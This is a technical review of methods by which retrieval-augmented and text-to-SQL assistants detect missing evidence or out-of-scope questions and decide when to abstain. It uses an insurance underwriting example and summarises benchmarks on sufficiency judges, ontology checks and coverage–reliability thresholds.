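**Relevance scores** tend to accept passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact. The score in the table comes from a language model and looks fairly good, but the test may overstate how well it works. In one dataset, the replacement passages usually shared fewer words with the question, and a word-matching measure alone scored 0.941. On its worst dataset, the relevance score fell to 0.541.

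Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found another reason why retrieval scores can look better at detecting missing answers than they are. Some tests label a set of passages insufficient if it lacks the passage that the dataset marks as the source of the answer, even though other passages may contain the answer too. A language model that read the passages classified 28 percent of these "insufficient" sets as containing the answer with a weak search engine, and 72 percent with the strongest one. Under the faulty labels, the retrieval score was the best detector because it predicts whether the search found the marked passage. Under labels based on the passages' content, the answering model's own estimate was best, although its lead was not significant with the two strongest search engines.

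**Stated confidence** is the model's estimate, when prompted, of how likely its draft answer is to be right. This estimate can be high even when the passages don't support the answer. For example, a model trained on a lot of insurance text may give a high estimate for a renewal rule that the manual does not contain.

A system can measure **agreement among samples** by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and grouping the answers by meaning. Researchers call the spread of answers across these groups semantic entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers split six, three and one over three renewal rules, H is about 0.90, and the system might abstain. If all ten state the same rule, H is 0 and the system answers, even if the rule appears nowhere in the manual. The method therefore catches guesses that vary between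 samples but misses an improvised answer that the model repeats every time.

**A claim check** compares the finished answer with the passages, often one claim at a time. *SURE-RAG* (2026) labels each answer as supported, refuted or insufficient. "Insufficient" includes cases where a passage names the right entity but not the needed relationship. A claim check can wrongly accept an answer that nearly matches the passages, such as one that applies the fire condition to flood. Its verdicts also depend on which model does the checking, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* found when two judges graded the same answers.

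The three methods that read draft or finished answers did especially badly on NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events that no model could have learned about in training. They scored between 0.505 and 0.520, which is close to guessing. The model was confident in answers that the evidence did not support.

### Asking whether the context suffices

The sufficiency judge avoids this problem by reading only the question and the passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its current form. It defines context as sufficient for a question if some answer would be plausible given the information in that context.

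The judge does not need to be given the right answer, so it can run while users are asking questions. A context that contains a wrong answer still counts as sufficient, so the judge does not protect against outdated pages. The answer may depend on combining facts in the context, but not on inventing links between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. It would if the context added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A context can also be insufficient because it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A mention of Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

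The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand, marking whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93 percent of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and with 87 percent without the example. With so few cases, Gemini's true accuracy with the example could be anywhere from about 87 to 96 percent. For comparison, the researchers gave an older claim checker the reference answer and used it to test whether the context supported that answer. When the checker classed a context as sufficient, it was right 94 percent of the time, but it missed 27 percent of the sufficient contexts.

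They then used the judge to sort questions from three datasets. When the context was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts. Yet the leading models of the time answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the model had learned the answer, or the one fact missing from the context, in training.

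Joren and colleagues therefore considered it too strict to abstain whenever the judge finds the context insufficient. A company that wants answers only from its manual may disagree, because it would regard many correct answers given without sufficient context as lucky improvisation.

Supplying passages also made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages let the models answer more questions. It is also consistent with the Minecraft study, where retrieval raised abstention on questions that the saved pages could not answer.

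Their own method combines the judge's label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b·s + c·p

Here, s is 1 if the judge found the context sufficient and 0 if not, and p is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The researchers fitted the weights a, b and c to questions with known outcomes. The system abstains when P(wrong) is above a chosen limit.

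At the same coverage, this usually gave more accurate answers than confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10 points for Gemma 27B at the most cautious settings and more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70 percent coverage. For Gemma on Musique, the weight b came out as zero, so the judge added nothing. Joren and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma got only 18.4 percent of those questions right to begin with. Another possible reason is that they used a cheaper judge here, which read the context in chunks and called it sufficient if any one chunk was. Musique questions combine two to four facts, which may be in different chunks.

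The label is also only yes or no. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* mentions a 2026 benchmark that instead grades evidence on five levels and showed that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts.

### Checking the evidence before the model answers

A large judge adds an expensive step to every question. Chen and colleagues built a cheaper detector, RINSE, which adds up three scores:

- The first splits the question into short overlapping phrases and looks for the best match for each phrase in any passage. A low score suggests that the passages leave out part of the question.
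- The second looks for a stretch of text that could serve as an answer, and compares it with the option "no answer".
- The third gives the five best passages together to a small language model, and checks whether the model's internal activity looks more like earlier sufficient cases or earlier insufficient ones.

RINSE corrects each score for the number of passages, since more passages tend to raise it. RINSE averaged 0.837 on the six datasets, against 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna as a judge, and typically took 36.5 milliseconds per question. Some of its lead comes from the scoring method, because GPT-6 Luna could answer only yes or no and so gave both sides the same label in 26 to 57 percent of pairs. On passages from real search engines, the two were nearly level, at 0.813 and 0.800.

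The practical benefit was smaller than these scores suggest. The researchers gave 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the insufficient cases, while the models in Setiawan's test almost never answered when the documents lacked the answer. Chen's cases are probably harder because many contain most of the needed evidence and lack only one fact.

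When RINSE controlled whether the answering model was called, the average share of insufficient cases answered fell from 63.6 to 51.1 percent, and the share of sufficient cases answered fell from 86.1 to 78.3 percent. At these rates, RINSE blocks more answers to supported questions than to unsupported ones if the retrieved evidence is insufficient for fewer than about 38 percent of a company's questions.

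### An evidence critic

CoRM-RAG, the system in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), scores passages by predicting whether each will lead the model to the right answer even when the user asks the question badly.

The evidence critic is a small model that scores retrieved passages. To train it, researchers rewrote each question in five ways. Some versions contained a false assumption, such as that Michelangelo painted the Mona Lisa, and others contained a mistaken belief about the subject or an unrelated sentence. A larger model then answered every version using one passage at a time. The passage's score was the share of versions the model answered correctly, so four out of five gave 0.8. The critic learned to predict this score from the question and the passage. In use, it scores the top 100 search results. If the best score is below a set threshold, the system abstains.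 Otherwise, the answering model receives only the passages above the threshold.

The researchers tested the critic on 3,610 questions rewritten in the same ways, with Qwen3 8B as the answering model. Qwen3 8B got 52.6 percent right when it answered everything, 62.0 percent when it answered the 80 percent that the critic rated highest, and 78.0 percent when it answered only the top half. For every 100 questions, answering only half reduced wrong answers from about 47 to 11, but also reduced right answers from about 53 to 39. With an ordinary relevance ranker, abstaining on the lowest-scoring questions hardly improved accuracy.

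Every question in this test has a known answer. For 882 of them, the search failed to return the answer in the top 100 passages. The critic can predict when an answer is likely to be wrong, but the experiment therefore does not test whether it can detect questions that the collection cannot answer.

### Does more searching help?

If the evidence looks insufficient, the obvious next step is to search again. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how this affects abstention. Half of their 1,188 questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the question contains a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?), or it leaves out a necessary detail.

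Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from about 54 to 48 percent. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Abstention in the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and in Kimi K2 it rose slightly. As the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but its abstention kept getting worse. This agrees with the drop that Thakur and colleagues found after repeated retrieval.

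In the Minecraft study, though, the first retrieval greatly improved abstention, probably because the questions were of a different kind. A model can recognise the tiger question as faulty without reading anything, so search results mostly distract it, but it has to search the wiki to discover that copper horse armor is missing.

Whether a model abstains also depends on what the search returns. When all the relevant documents signalled that a question had no answer, for example by stating that something is uncertain, models abstained on 89 to 99 percent of the questions. When all of them seemed to support an answer, models abstained on only 16 to 20 percent. Documents signalling that a question had no answer made up only 13 to 22 percent of what the search returned, because people mostly write down what they know.

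The researchers added ten such documents to the collection for each question, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low. An insurer may do better to put a line directly above the renewal table saying the table is complete, since a search that finds the table will probably find that line too.

Changing the prompt helped more. Telling the models that abstaining is acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2 to 60.2 percent across six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised correct abstention to 63.4 percent, with accuracy at 69.6 percent.

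### Checking each required fact

A judge that reads all the passages at once can overlook a single missing fact. Suppose the underwriter asks, "Is the loss-ratio limit for renewals higher for flood than for fire?" The renewal table gives a limit of 60 percent for fire, and the page on flood claims gives a reserve of 40 percent of the sum insured for each new claim. Neither gives the renewal limit for flood, but together they mention flood, fire, renewals, loss ratios and two percentages, so a judge could easily classify them as sufficient.

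Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, describe a system called Certify that checks each required fact separately. Applied to this question, it would work as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into requirements without seeing any documents. Here they are A, the limit for fire; B, the limit for flood; and C, which of the two is higher. C needs both A and B.
2. The system searches for A and B separately.
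3. For each passage found, a model answers one narrow question, such as "Does this passage state the loss-ratio limit for renewing flood policies?" The table supplies A. The claims page contains a percentage, but it is for reserves, so the model should reject it for B.
4. Software starts with the facts found and adds any conclusion whose required facts are all present. It repeats this until nothing changes. It has A but not B, so it cannot add C.
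5. The system abstains on the comparison and names B as the missing fact.

The system could reply, "The manual sets a limit of 60 percent for fire. I found no limit for flood, so I cannot compare them."

The fourth step uses no language model and cannot miss a requirement. The model can still make mistakes earlier, by splitting the question badly or accepting the wrong passage. Certify therefore also checks that each accepted passage is about the right entity and not a similar one.

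To test the system, Zhang and Sun paired questions with copies made unanswerable by deleting the passages behind a needed fact. The results on two datasets were:

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable copies answered, without the entity check | 20.6% | 13.2% |
| Unanswerable copies answered, with the entity check | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Answerable originals answered, with the entity check | 44.3% | 22.8% |

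When Certify abstained on an unanswerable copy, it correctly identified the deleted fact in 87.6 percent of the cases where the researchers could trace it, compared with 48.2 percent for a random choice. But it answered fewer than half of the answerable questions and used about 17 to 22 model calls on each, compared with one for basic RAG.

Gathering better evidence seems to matter more than the logic. Zhang and Sun scored each system on the share of cases it answered correctly or rightly abstained on, so a system that always abstains gets 50 percent. The method from *Sufficient Context*, in its default form with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, scored 48.4 and 48.9 percent on the two datasets. When the same judge assessed passages collected by a multi-step search agent, and its verdict determined whether the agent's answer was kept, the scores were 78.0 and 62.1 percent. Certify scored 78.7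 and 60.4 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference.

A system that can name the missing fact can also search for it. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a judge to name what is missing. For example, a system asked for the birth country of the director of *Home Alone* may find that the director is Chris Columbus but not find where he was born. The judge then reports Columbus's name and the missing attribute, country of birth, and the system adds both to its next search.

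### When the search missed the answer

All of these detectors see only the passages that the search returned, so even a perfect one cannot distinguish a gap in the manual from a failed search. The difference matters because the manual's owners have to fill a gap, while an engineer has to fix the search. Failed searches are common. Kochergin and Konovalov cite an analysis of TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, where failed searches account for 50 to 74 percent of the questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable.

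Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, traced the evidence for 5,883 questions from the original Wikipedia page to the model's prompt. The top ten results included text from the right page for 92.7 percent of the questions, but the exact evidence reached the model for only 59.5 percent. For 16.5 percent, the exact evidence was in the index but not in the three passages that the model received. Most of the remaining cases involved changes in formatting or wording, some of them harmless.

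For 7.6 percent of the questions, however, software had lost part of the evidence before indexing the page, usually a table cell, header or caption. On the page for the film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*, the software dropped the cell that named the producers. When asked who produced the film, the model gave the director's name. If the insurer's software dropped a flood row from the renewal table, the assistant would report a gap that does not exist, and searching the index again would not find the row.

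Sometimes the index contains a needed passage but the system never searches for it. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a checklist of the sub-questions it still had to answer. On 1,000 questions, the number of wrong answers with a required passage missing fell from 382 to 234. The search engine and documents stayed the same, so any passage the agent found only with the checklist must already have been retrievable.

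Total failures fell only from 551 to 533, because the agent now more often abstained or decided too early that it had enough evidence. Wei and colleagues also point out that finding a passage proves the search engine could reach it, but failing to find it does not prove that the engine couldn't.

After a failed search, the assistant can therefore say "I did not find a rule for flood renewals", but not "The manual has no rule for flood renewals". The stronger statement needs either a declaration that the renewal table is complete or a check of the original pages. Even a deliberate check can miss something. Zhang and Sun deleted facts to make the unanswerable copies, then searched the rest of the collection for other passages that stated those facts and deleted them too. A later audit estimated that the deleted fact survived somewhere in 2.6 percent of cases on one dataset and 4.6 percent on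 the other.

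## How can an ontology, semantic layer or database schema show that a question is out of scope?

An assistant that searches a manual can report only that it did not find a rule. A semantic layer allows a firmer answer because software can read its finite list of measures, dimensions and joins in full. If software checks the whole list and finds no link between policies and brokers, the layer has none, and a better search engine would not find one.

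The structural check relies on this. A language model turns the question into a formal request, and software looks up every term and link in it. The first one that does not exist stops the process with an error that names it. For the loss ratio of broker-sold flood policies last quarter, the lookups would go as follows:

| Part of the request | What the software looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | The list of measures | Found |
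| Last quarter | The dimensions of the loss ratio | Found |
| Flood policies | The dimensions, then the stored lines of business | Found |
| Sold by a broker | The links that lead from policies | Not found: policies have no link to brokers |

The assistant can now reply that the data does not link policies to brokers, and the owners of the layer can see what to add. The assistant still should not say that the company has no such records, because they may be in a table that nobody has connected to the layer. The underwriter's other question, whether staff may renew the policies, fails immediately because the layer has no term for permission.

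The weak point is the first step, where the model translates the underwriter's question into a request. The software checks only the request, so if the model translates "broker-sold" as "sold by agent", every lookup succeeds and the software doesn't flag the question as out of scope.

### Schema, ontology and compiled layer

A database schema gives the weakest check. The database rejects a query that names a nonexistent table or column, but SQL allows a join between any two columns of comparable type. Suppose the insurer numbers its brokers and its agents separately, each from 1 upwards. A model could join the broker directory to the column that records each policy's agent. The query would run and credit broker 17 with agent 17's policies.

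An ontology can block that join because it defines which kinds of things each relationship connects. If "sold by agent" connects policies to agents, a query that uses it to connect a policy to a broker breaks that definition.

A compiled layer, the runtime form in Rumiantsau and Fokeev's terms, prevents such a join because the model does not write the SQL. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which software gives the model a short list of identifiers to pick from for each question. The model cannot name a table, a column or a join condition. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that answers only from a pool of queries written in advance. Its designers chose this approach in 2021, when they did not trust a model with their complicated schema. People choose the tables and columns once for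 each type of question, and the system returns no number for a question that matches no type.

An advisory layer, the context form, is only text in the prompt, so it cannot return an error.

### What the evidence says about enforcement

The benchmark by Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested only the advisory form, although their employer, Cube, sells the compiled one. The short document raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points but left almost a third of the answers wrong. Many of the wrong answers involved calculations that the document did not define, such as percentiles, correlations and rankings with a cutoff. Others were to questions that needed long, intricate queries.

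The document also prevented some false reports that nothing had happened. The sales data ended in 2009, but models without the document tended to count "last quarter" back from today's date, so their queries returned no rows. The document included an instruction to count from the last day in the data.

The benchmark does not test whether either form makes a system abstain when it should. Every question had a reference query, so none was out of scope, and the researchers did not count silent errors separately. They describe their gain as a lower bound on what a compiled layer could achieve, but they did not test one. A compiled layer might improve accuracy by less, because a compiler with no definition of a percentile would refuse questions about percentiles, including any that a model would have got right by writing its own SQL. Refusals were the typical failure of the compiled layer in a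 benchmark by dbt Labs, another vendor.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) compares advice and enforcement more closely, using 100 reporting questions written for an invented group of car dealers with ten approved metrics. The model receives all the definitions and returns either SQL or a refusal labelled by type, such as one for an undefined metric. Software then checks the SQL's tables, formula, joins, level of detail, filters, access rights and query cost. If it finds violations, it sends the model a list, and the model has up to three chances to fix the query or abstain. This process used about five times as many tokens as plain text-to-SQL and took 1.3 times as long.

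With the checks in force, four models from three providers never violated the rules on filters and access. Without the checks, but with exact definitions in the prompt, the models broke the access rules on 35 to 47 percent of the questions, for instance by showing a regional manager the whole country's figures. That gap overstates the value of enforcement. The prompt used without the checks did not contain the access policy, so the models could not have followed it. The same checks also both corrected and scored the queries, so a count of zero was nearly guaranteed.

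Pillai's more useful finding is that the checks could not enforce refusal when a request used an undefined metric, and even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse. Software can verify that a query uses the approved formula for service revenue, but not that the user meant service revenue by "customer lifetime value", a term the layer does not define.

### Checking a query against an ontology

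Allemang and Sequeda (2024) describe an early form of the structural check for ontologies in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*. Both worked at data.world, which sells a product containing the check. They had noticed that GPT-4's faulty queries tended to connect real things incorrectly, and an ontology contains the information needed to detect those errors.

A relationship in an ontology can have a domain, the kind of thing it starts from, and a range, the kind of thing it leads to. In one insurance ontology, "against" has the domain *claim* and the range *policy coverage detail*, and "has policy" leads from the coverage detail to the policy. The path from a claim to its policy therefore has two steps. GPT-4 often wrote only one, using "against" to link a claim directly to a policy, presumably because people usually talk about claims that way.

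The check works without a language model:

1. Software takes the pattern of the query and treats it as a small set of facts: X is a claim, Y is a policy, and X is against Y.
2. It looks up "against" in the ontology and finds that Y must be a policy coverage detail.
3. It checks whether a policy is a kind of policy coverage detail. The ontology does not list it as one, so the query breaks the range rule.
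4. It writes a sentence that explains the problem.

Other rules compare two relationships that involve the same thing, Y. If one leads to Y and the other starts from it, the range of the first must be compatible with the domain of the second. Another rule prohibits relationships that the ontology does not contain, and two more prohibit showing users internal identifiers instead of names.

For the repair, GPT-4 receives the faulty query and the list of problems, but not the question or the ontology, and rewrites the query. The check then runs again. If the query still breaks a rule after three repairs, the system returns "unknown" without running it.

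On the insurance benchmark, this approach answered 72.55 percent of questions correctly and 19.44 percent incorrectly, and returned "unknown" for 8 percent. GPT-4 with the ontology but no check had earlier scored 54.2 percent right and 45.8 percent wrong. The new system answered about 92 percent of the questions (its coverage) and was wrong on 21 percent of those (its selective risk). The share of wrong answers ranged from 10.5 percent for simple questions on a few tables to 31 percent for complex questions on many tables.

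These results are good, but they provide little evidence about out-of-scope questions. Every question in the benchmark had a right answer, so each "unknown" was a needless abstention, though better than a wrong number. The check also rarely caught missing terms, as the rule against relationships that the ontology does not contain accounted for only 4 percent of the times that a rule fired. Rules about domains and ranges accounted for about two thirds, so the check mostly corrected wrong connections between terms that did exist.

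The check may also have flagged queries that were already right. Only 42.9 percent of the questions got a first query that passed the check and gave the right answer, compared with 54.2 percent answered correctly using the same prompt without the check. Chance differences between the runs might explain some of the gap. Allemang and Sequeda did not count false alarms, but their rules make some likely, because they treat any two classes as incompatible unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other. The rules also ignored filters, so a query with the wrong code for "broker" would have passed.

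Later systems also check queries, retry those that fail, and eventually give up. *Symbolic Separation* (2026), which describes an assistant for operational data, separates the possible outcomes. An incomplete or ambiguous request waits for clarification, and an invalid one is marked "rejected". A valid request is marked "failed" if its query still breaks the ontology's rules when the retries run out. This distinction helps users because they can clarify an ambiguous request but can't fix a query that the model keeps getting wrong.

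### When the ontology is the one at fault

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, studied the errors of the check itself. They illustrate the possibilities with a small invented ontology:

| Question | The agent's query | The check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flags it: only people have birth dates, and no city is a person | Error caught |
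| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flags it: the data uses "population", but the ontology does not declare it | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passes it: every type fits | Error missed |

The situation in the second row is common because ontologies often describe less than the data contains. The researchers cite a survey of linked data on the web in which 14.3 percent of the statements used undefined properties. A false alarm makes the agent abstain needlessly or, worse, retry and replace a right answer with a wrong one.

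Their main test used UniProt, a public database of proteins with an ontology written by experts. They compared this ontology with one that software derived from the data by counting which kinds of things occur together, and with others that a language model wrote from a summary of the data. The experts' ontology wrongly flagged more correct answers than either alternative. Among real answers from the agents, those it flagged were only slightly more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random.

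This is hard to reconcile with the large gain on the insurance benchmark, but the two settings differ. The insurance ontology described the data that GPT-4 was querying, whereas the biologists published theirs for general use. GPT-4 in 2024 also made many structural mistakes that a check could find. A company can find out which case it resembles by running the check on queries its analysts have already confirmed and counting how many the check flags.

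### How well do models notice the gap themselves?

A structural check examines only the request, so the system also needs a model that detects when a question does not fit. Such questions are common. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20 percent of users' questions were ambiguous or unanswerable.

Researchers wrote 80 problem questions for a database of cancer biomarkers, ten in each of eight categories, and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B. With written rules on when to reply "unanswerable question", the model detected 37 percent. When the prompt also contained worked examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, it detected almost 80 percent. The second figure is probably too high, because the software picked the most similar unanswerable examples from the same set of 80.

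The model recognised nearly all questions about missing columns, such as one about the 3D structure of a protein. It caught only half of those about missing values, such as a request for genes in "Martian cancer tissues", and at best three in ten where several columns could fit, as with "the score" for a gene. The prompt listed the columns but not the values stored in them, so the model had no direct way to find out that a value was missing. Software can check by looking up "Martian" in the column before it runs the query. A missing value then means "none" if someone has declared the column complete, and "unknown" otherwise.

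*SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests a safety layer that reviews a query after another model has written it. Its 4,200 cases come from three hospital databases. In half the cases, the question is answerable and the query is either right or wrong. In the other half, the question is ambiguous or unanswerable but still comes with a query, as it would in practice. In one example, the question is about a patient's address, which the database does not record. The query fetches the "admission_location" column and renames it "address".

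They tried several ways of organising the review, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Unanswerable questions recognised | Answerable questions wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the question first, then review the query | 93.0% | about 20% |
| Do both in one step | 70.7% | about 1% |
| One step, with the classifier's opinion as a hint and a verifier | 86.8% | about 4% |

The combined method looks like the best compromise for most companies. All the methods recognised small talk, such as a question about the weather. Questions that needed a missing column were harder to catch, and the one-step method caught 54 percent of the new ones, even though the prompt contained the full schema. Lee and colleagues found that models often judged a question by its wording without checking it against the schema. For example, a model might call a question about a diagnosis made "in other departments"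 ambiguous, when the database had no column for departments. No method caught more than 39 percent of the ambiguous questions.

### Suspicious prompts and false reports of missing data

The largest of these tests covers 16 models, some of them from autumn 2026. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, took 1,800 valid questions and made a flawed version of each. Some flawed versions ask for something that the database lacks, and others contradict themselves, leave out a condition or ask for a prediction. The researchers gave both versions to the models under three prompts, all of which allowed a model to return no query:

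| What the prompt told the model | Flaws recognised | Valid questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

The third prompt was false for half of the questions, but many models acted as if it were true. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B wrote a query for only 0.4 percent of the valid questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview performed best overall. With the milder warning, it recognised 71 percent of the flaws and still wrote a query for 99.5 percent of the valid questions. A mild warning is therefore worth adding, but its effect on valid questions depends on the model. The same warning reduced the share of valid questions for which DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a query to 45.5 percent.

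Newer models detect more of the flaws without a warning, but still miss more than half. Under the plain prompt, the detection rate rose from 28.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2 percent for Opus 5.5, and from 26.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 41.7 percent for its GPT-6.1 Sol.

When the researchers changed a question to ask for something absent from the schema, such as an actor's email address, models given the mild warning detected the problem 92 percent of the time. Detection fell to 59 percent when the researchers left an ordinary question unchanged and removed part of the schema it needed. An underwriter's question about brokers is of the second kind, because the question is normal and only the source is incomplete.

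Models did not always abstain when they recognised a flaw. One question was how many serious allergies a patient had, but the database recorded allergies without their severity. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and then counted all the allergies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe". ChatGLM-5.1 replied that the number could not be determined.

Lin and colleagues also classified 8,000 failed replies to flawed questions. In 73 percent, the model had supplied an unsupported interpretation or value. In 11 percent, it had misread the evidence in its prompt, either by treating a few sample rows as the whole database or by denying that a listed table or column existed. Such misreadings made up 1.5 percent of the failures when the prompt gave no warning and 58 percent when it asserted a flaw. There were fewer failures to classify under the second prompt, so the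 number of misreadings rose less than these percentages suggest. Still, a model told that a question is flawed will sometimes report a gap that does not exist.

This can also happen without pressure. One valid question was when Roma hosted the Olympic Games. Under the plain prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 replied that Roma did not appear in the city table and withheld the query. It had seen only sample rows, and running the query would have shown whether the database held the answer. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro also noted that Roma was absent and predicted an empty result, but it correctly wrote the query anyway. A company can avoid this error by having software search the full table before the assistant says that a value is missing.

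### Wrong answers that pass the check

Rumiantsau and Fokeev write that, for a concept outside the model of the data, a compiled layer "returns an error rather than a plausible wrong answer". The layer does this when a request contains an undefined term. But a question about an undefined concept may not produce an error, because the language model may use a defined term in the request instead.

Take the underwriter's question again, and suppose that the true figures for last quarter's flood policies were these:

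| Sold through | Earned premiums | Incurred losses | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | $500,000 | $200,000 | 40% |
| Brokers | $300,000 | $210,000 | 70% |
| Direct sales | $200,000 | $90,000 | 45% |
| All flood policies | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

The layer records which agent sold a policy, if any, so it does not distinguish broker sales from direct ones. The model substitutes the nearest match for "broker-sold" and requests the loss ratio for flood policies sold by agents. The measure and dimensions exist and the links are valid, so the compiler writes valid SQL. The assistant then reports 40 percent, when the real ratio for broker-sold flood policies is 70 percent. An underwriter who has no limit for flood and uses the 60 percent limit for fire as a rough guide would see no reason to worry.

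Other plausible requests would also compile. If the model dropped the words "broker-sold", it would get 50 percent. If it asked for policies without an agent, it would get 60 percent, a figure that combines broker and direct sales. No structural rule separates these requests from good ones, because each would be correct for a different question. The mistake happens when the model matches the user's words to terms in the source, a step database researchers call schema linking. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention a method that abstains at this step with a statistical guarantee.

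A definition can also go out of date. Suppose the finance department decides in January to include expenses in the loss ratio, and nobody updates the layer. With $60,000 of expenses, the ratio for all flood policies should now be 56 percent, but the compiler still returns 50. The error comes from the layer, not the language model. The layer applies the old formula to every user's query, so the error is consistent and one correction will fix it everywhere.

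Sometimes the model changes the question into one that the data can answer. In PremiseSQL, a user asked how many tweets were likely to appear next Wednesday. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a valid query that counted the tweets from past Wednesdays.

Repair loops may encourage this. Saxer and colleagues sent database errors back to the model for correction, up to three times, on 99 answerable questions. The errors disappeared, but the number of wrong results rose. When the database lacks something a question needs, the error is evidence of that gap, and a model that has to produce a query that runs may remove the error by choosing a term that exists. It is safer to retry after a syntax error but stop when a term the question needs is missing.

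A user can catch some of these substitutions if the reply shows what the system calculated. Pillai's system returns the definitions and filters with each answer. An underwriter who sees "40 percent, for flood policies sold by agents" instead of just "40 percent" has a chance to object. The insurer can also act earlier by adding "does not include brokers" to the description of the "sold by agent" dimension, which the model reads before selecting a dimension.

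## How should coverage be traded against reliability?

Every detector and check described so far lets some wrong answers through and blocks some right ones. If a company makes any of them stricter, the assistant will give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. How strict to make them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one.

### The decision rule

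Give a right answer a value of 1 and an abstention a value of a. A wrong answer has a value of −c, where the penalty c is its harm measured in units of the benefit of a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is

p − c(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than a. Adding c to both sides and dividing by 1 + c gives the rule, which is to answer only if

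p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Threshold if a = −0.2 | Threshold if a = 0 | Threshold if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always answer | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 9 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| 99 | 98.8% | 99% | 99.2% |

Suppose a correct loss ratio saves the underwriter $20 of work, and a wrong one costs the insurer $180 on average because it leads to some bad renewals. Then c is 9, and if an abstention is worth nothing, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. An abstention that names the missing link between brokers and policies might save $4 of searching, which makes a equal to 0.2 and raises the threshold from 90 to 92 percent. One that wastes $4 of the underwriter's time lowers the threshold from 90 to 88 percent. The value of an abstention matters more when errors cost less. At c = 1, the same three cases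 give thresholds of 50, 60 and 40 percent.

Chow derived this rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). It is usually stated with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and d for a rejection, and the system rejects when its best guess has a probability of 1 − d or less. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 − a and a wrong answer loses 1 + c. Scaling the loss for a wrong answer to 1 makes d equal to (1 − a)/(1 + c), so 1 − d is the threshold above and the two versions are equivalent.

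Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in benchmark prompts. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. This is the same rule with a = 0. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) They consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, since harm depends on the application and the users. This objection is fair for a public benchmark, but a company knows its application and its users. A rough estimate is often enough, because doubling c from 9 to 18 only raises the threshold from 90 to about 95 percent.

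The company also has to decide what counts as a right answer. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50 percent. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) notes that Chow's rule therefore never abstains between two labels when the penalty is 1 or less. With that penalty, if the underwriter asks whether staff may renew flood policies, the assistant would always answer "yes" or "no", even if the manual were empty. A company that wants answers only from its manual should therefore define p as the probability that the manual supports the answer. A renewal rule that the model made up then counts as wrong even if it is true.

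### The risk–coverage curve

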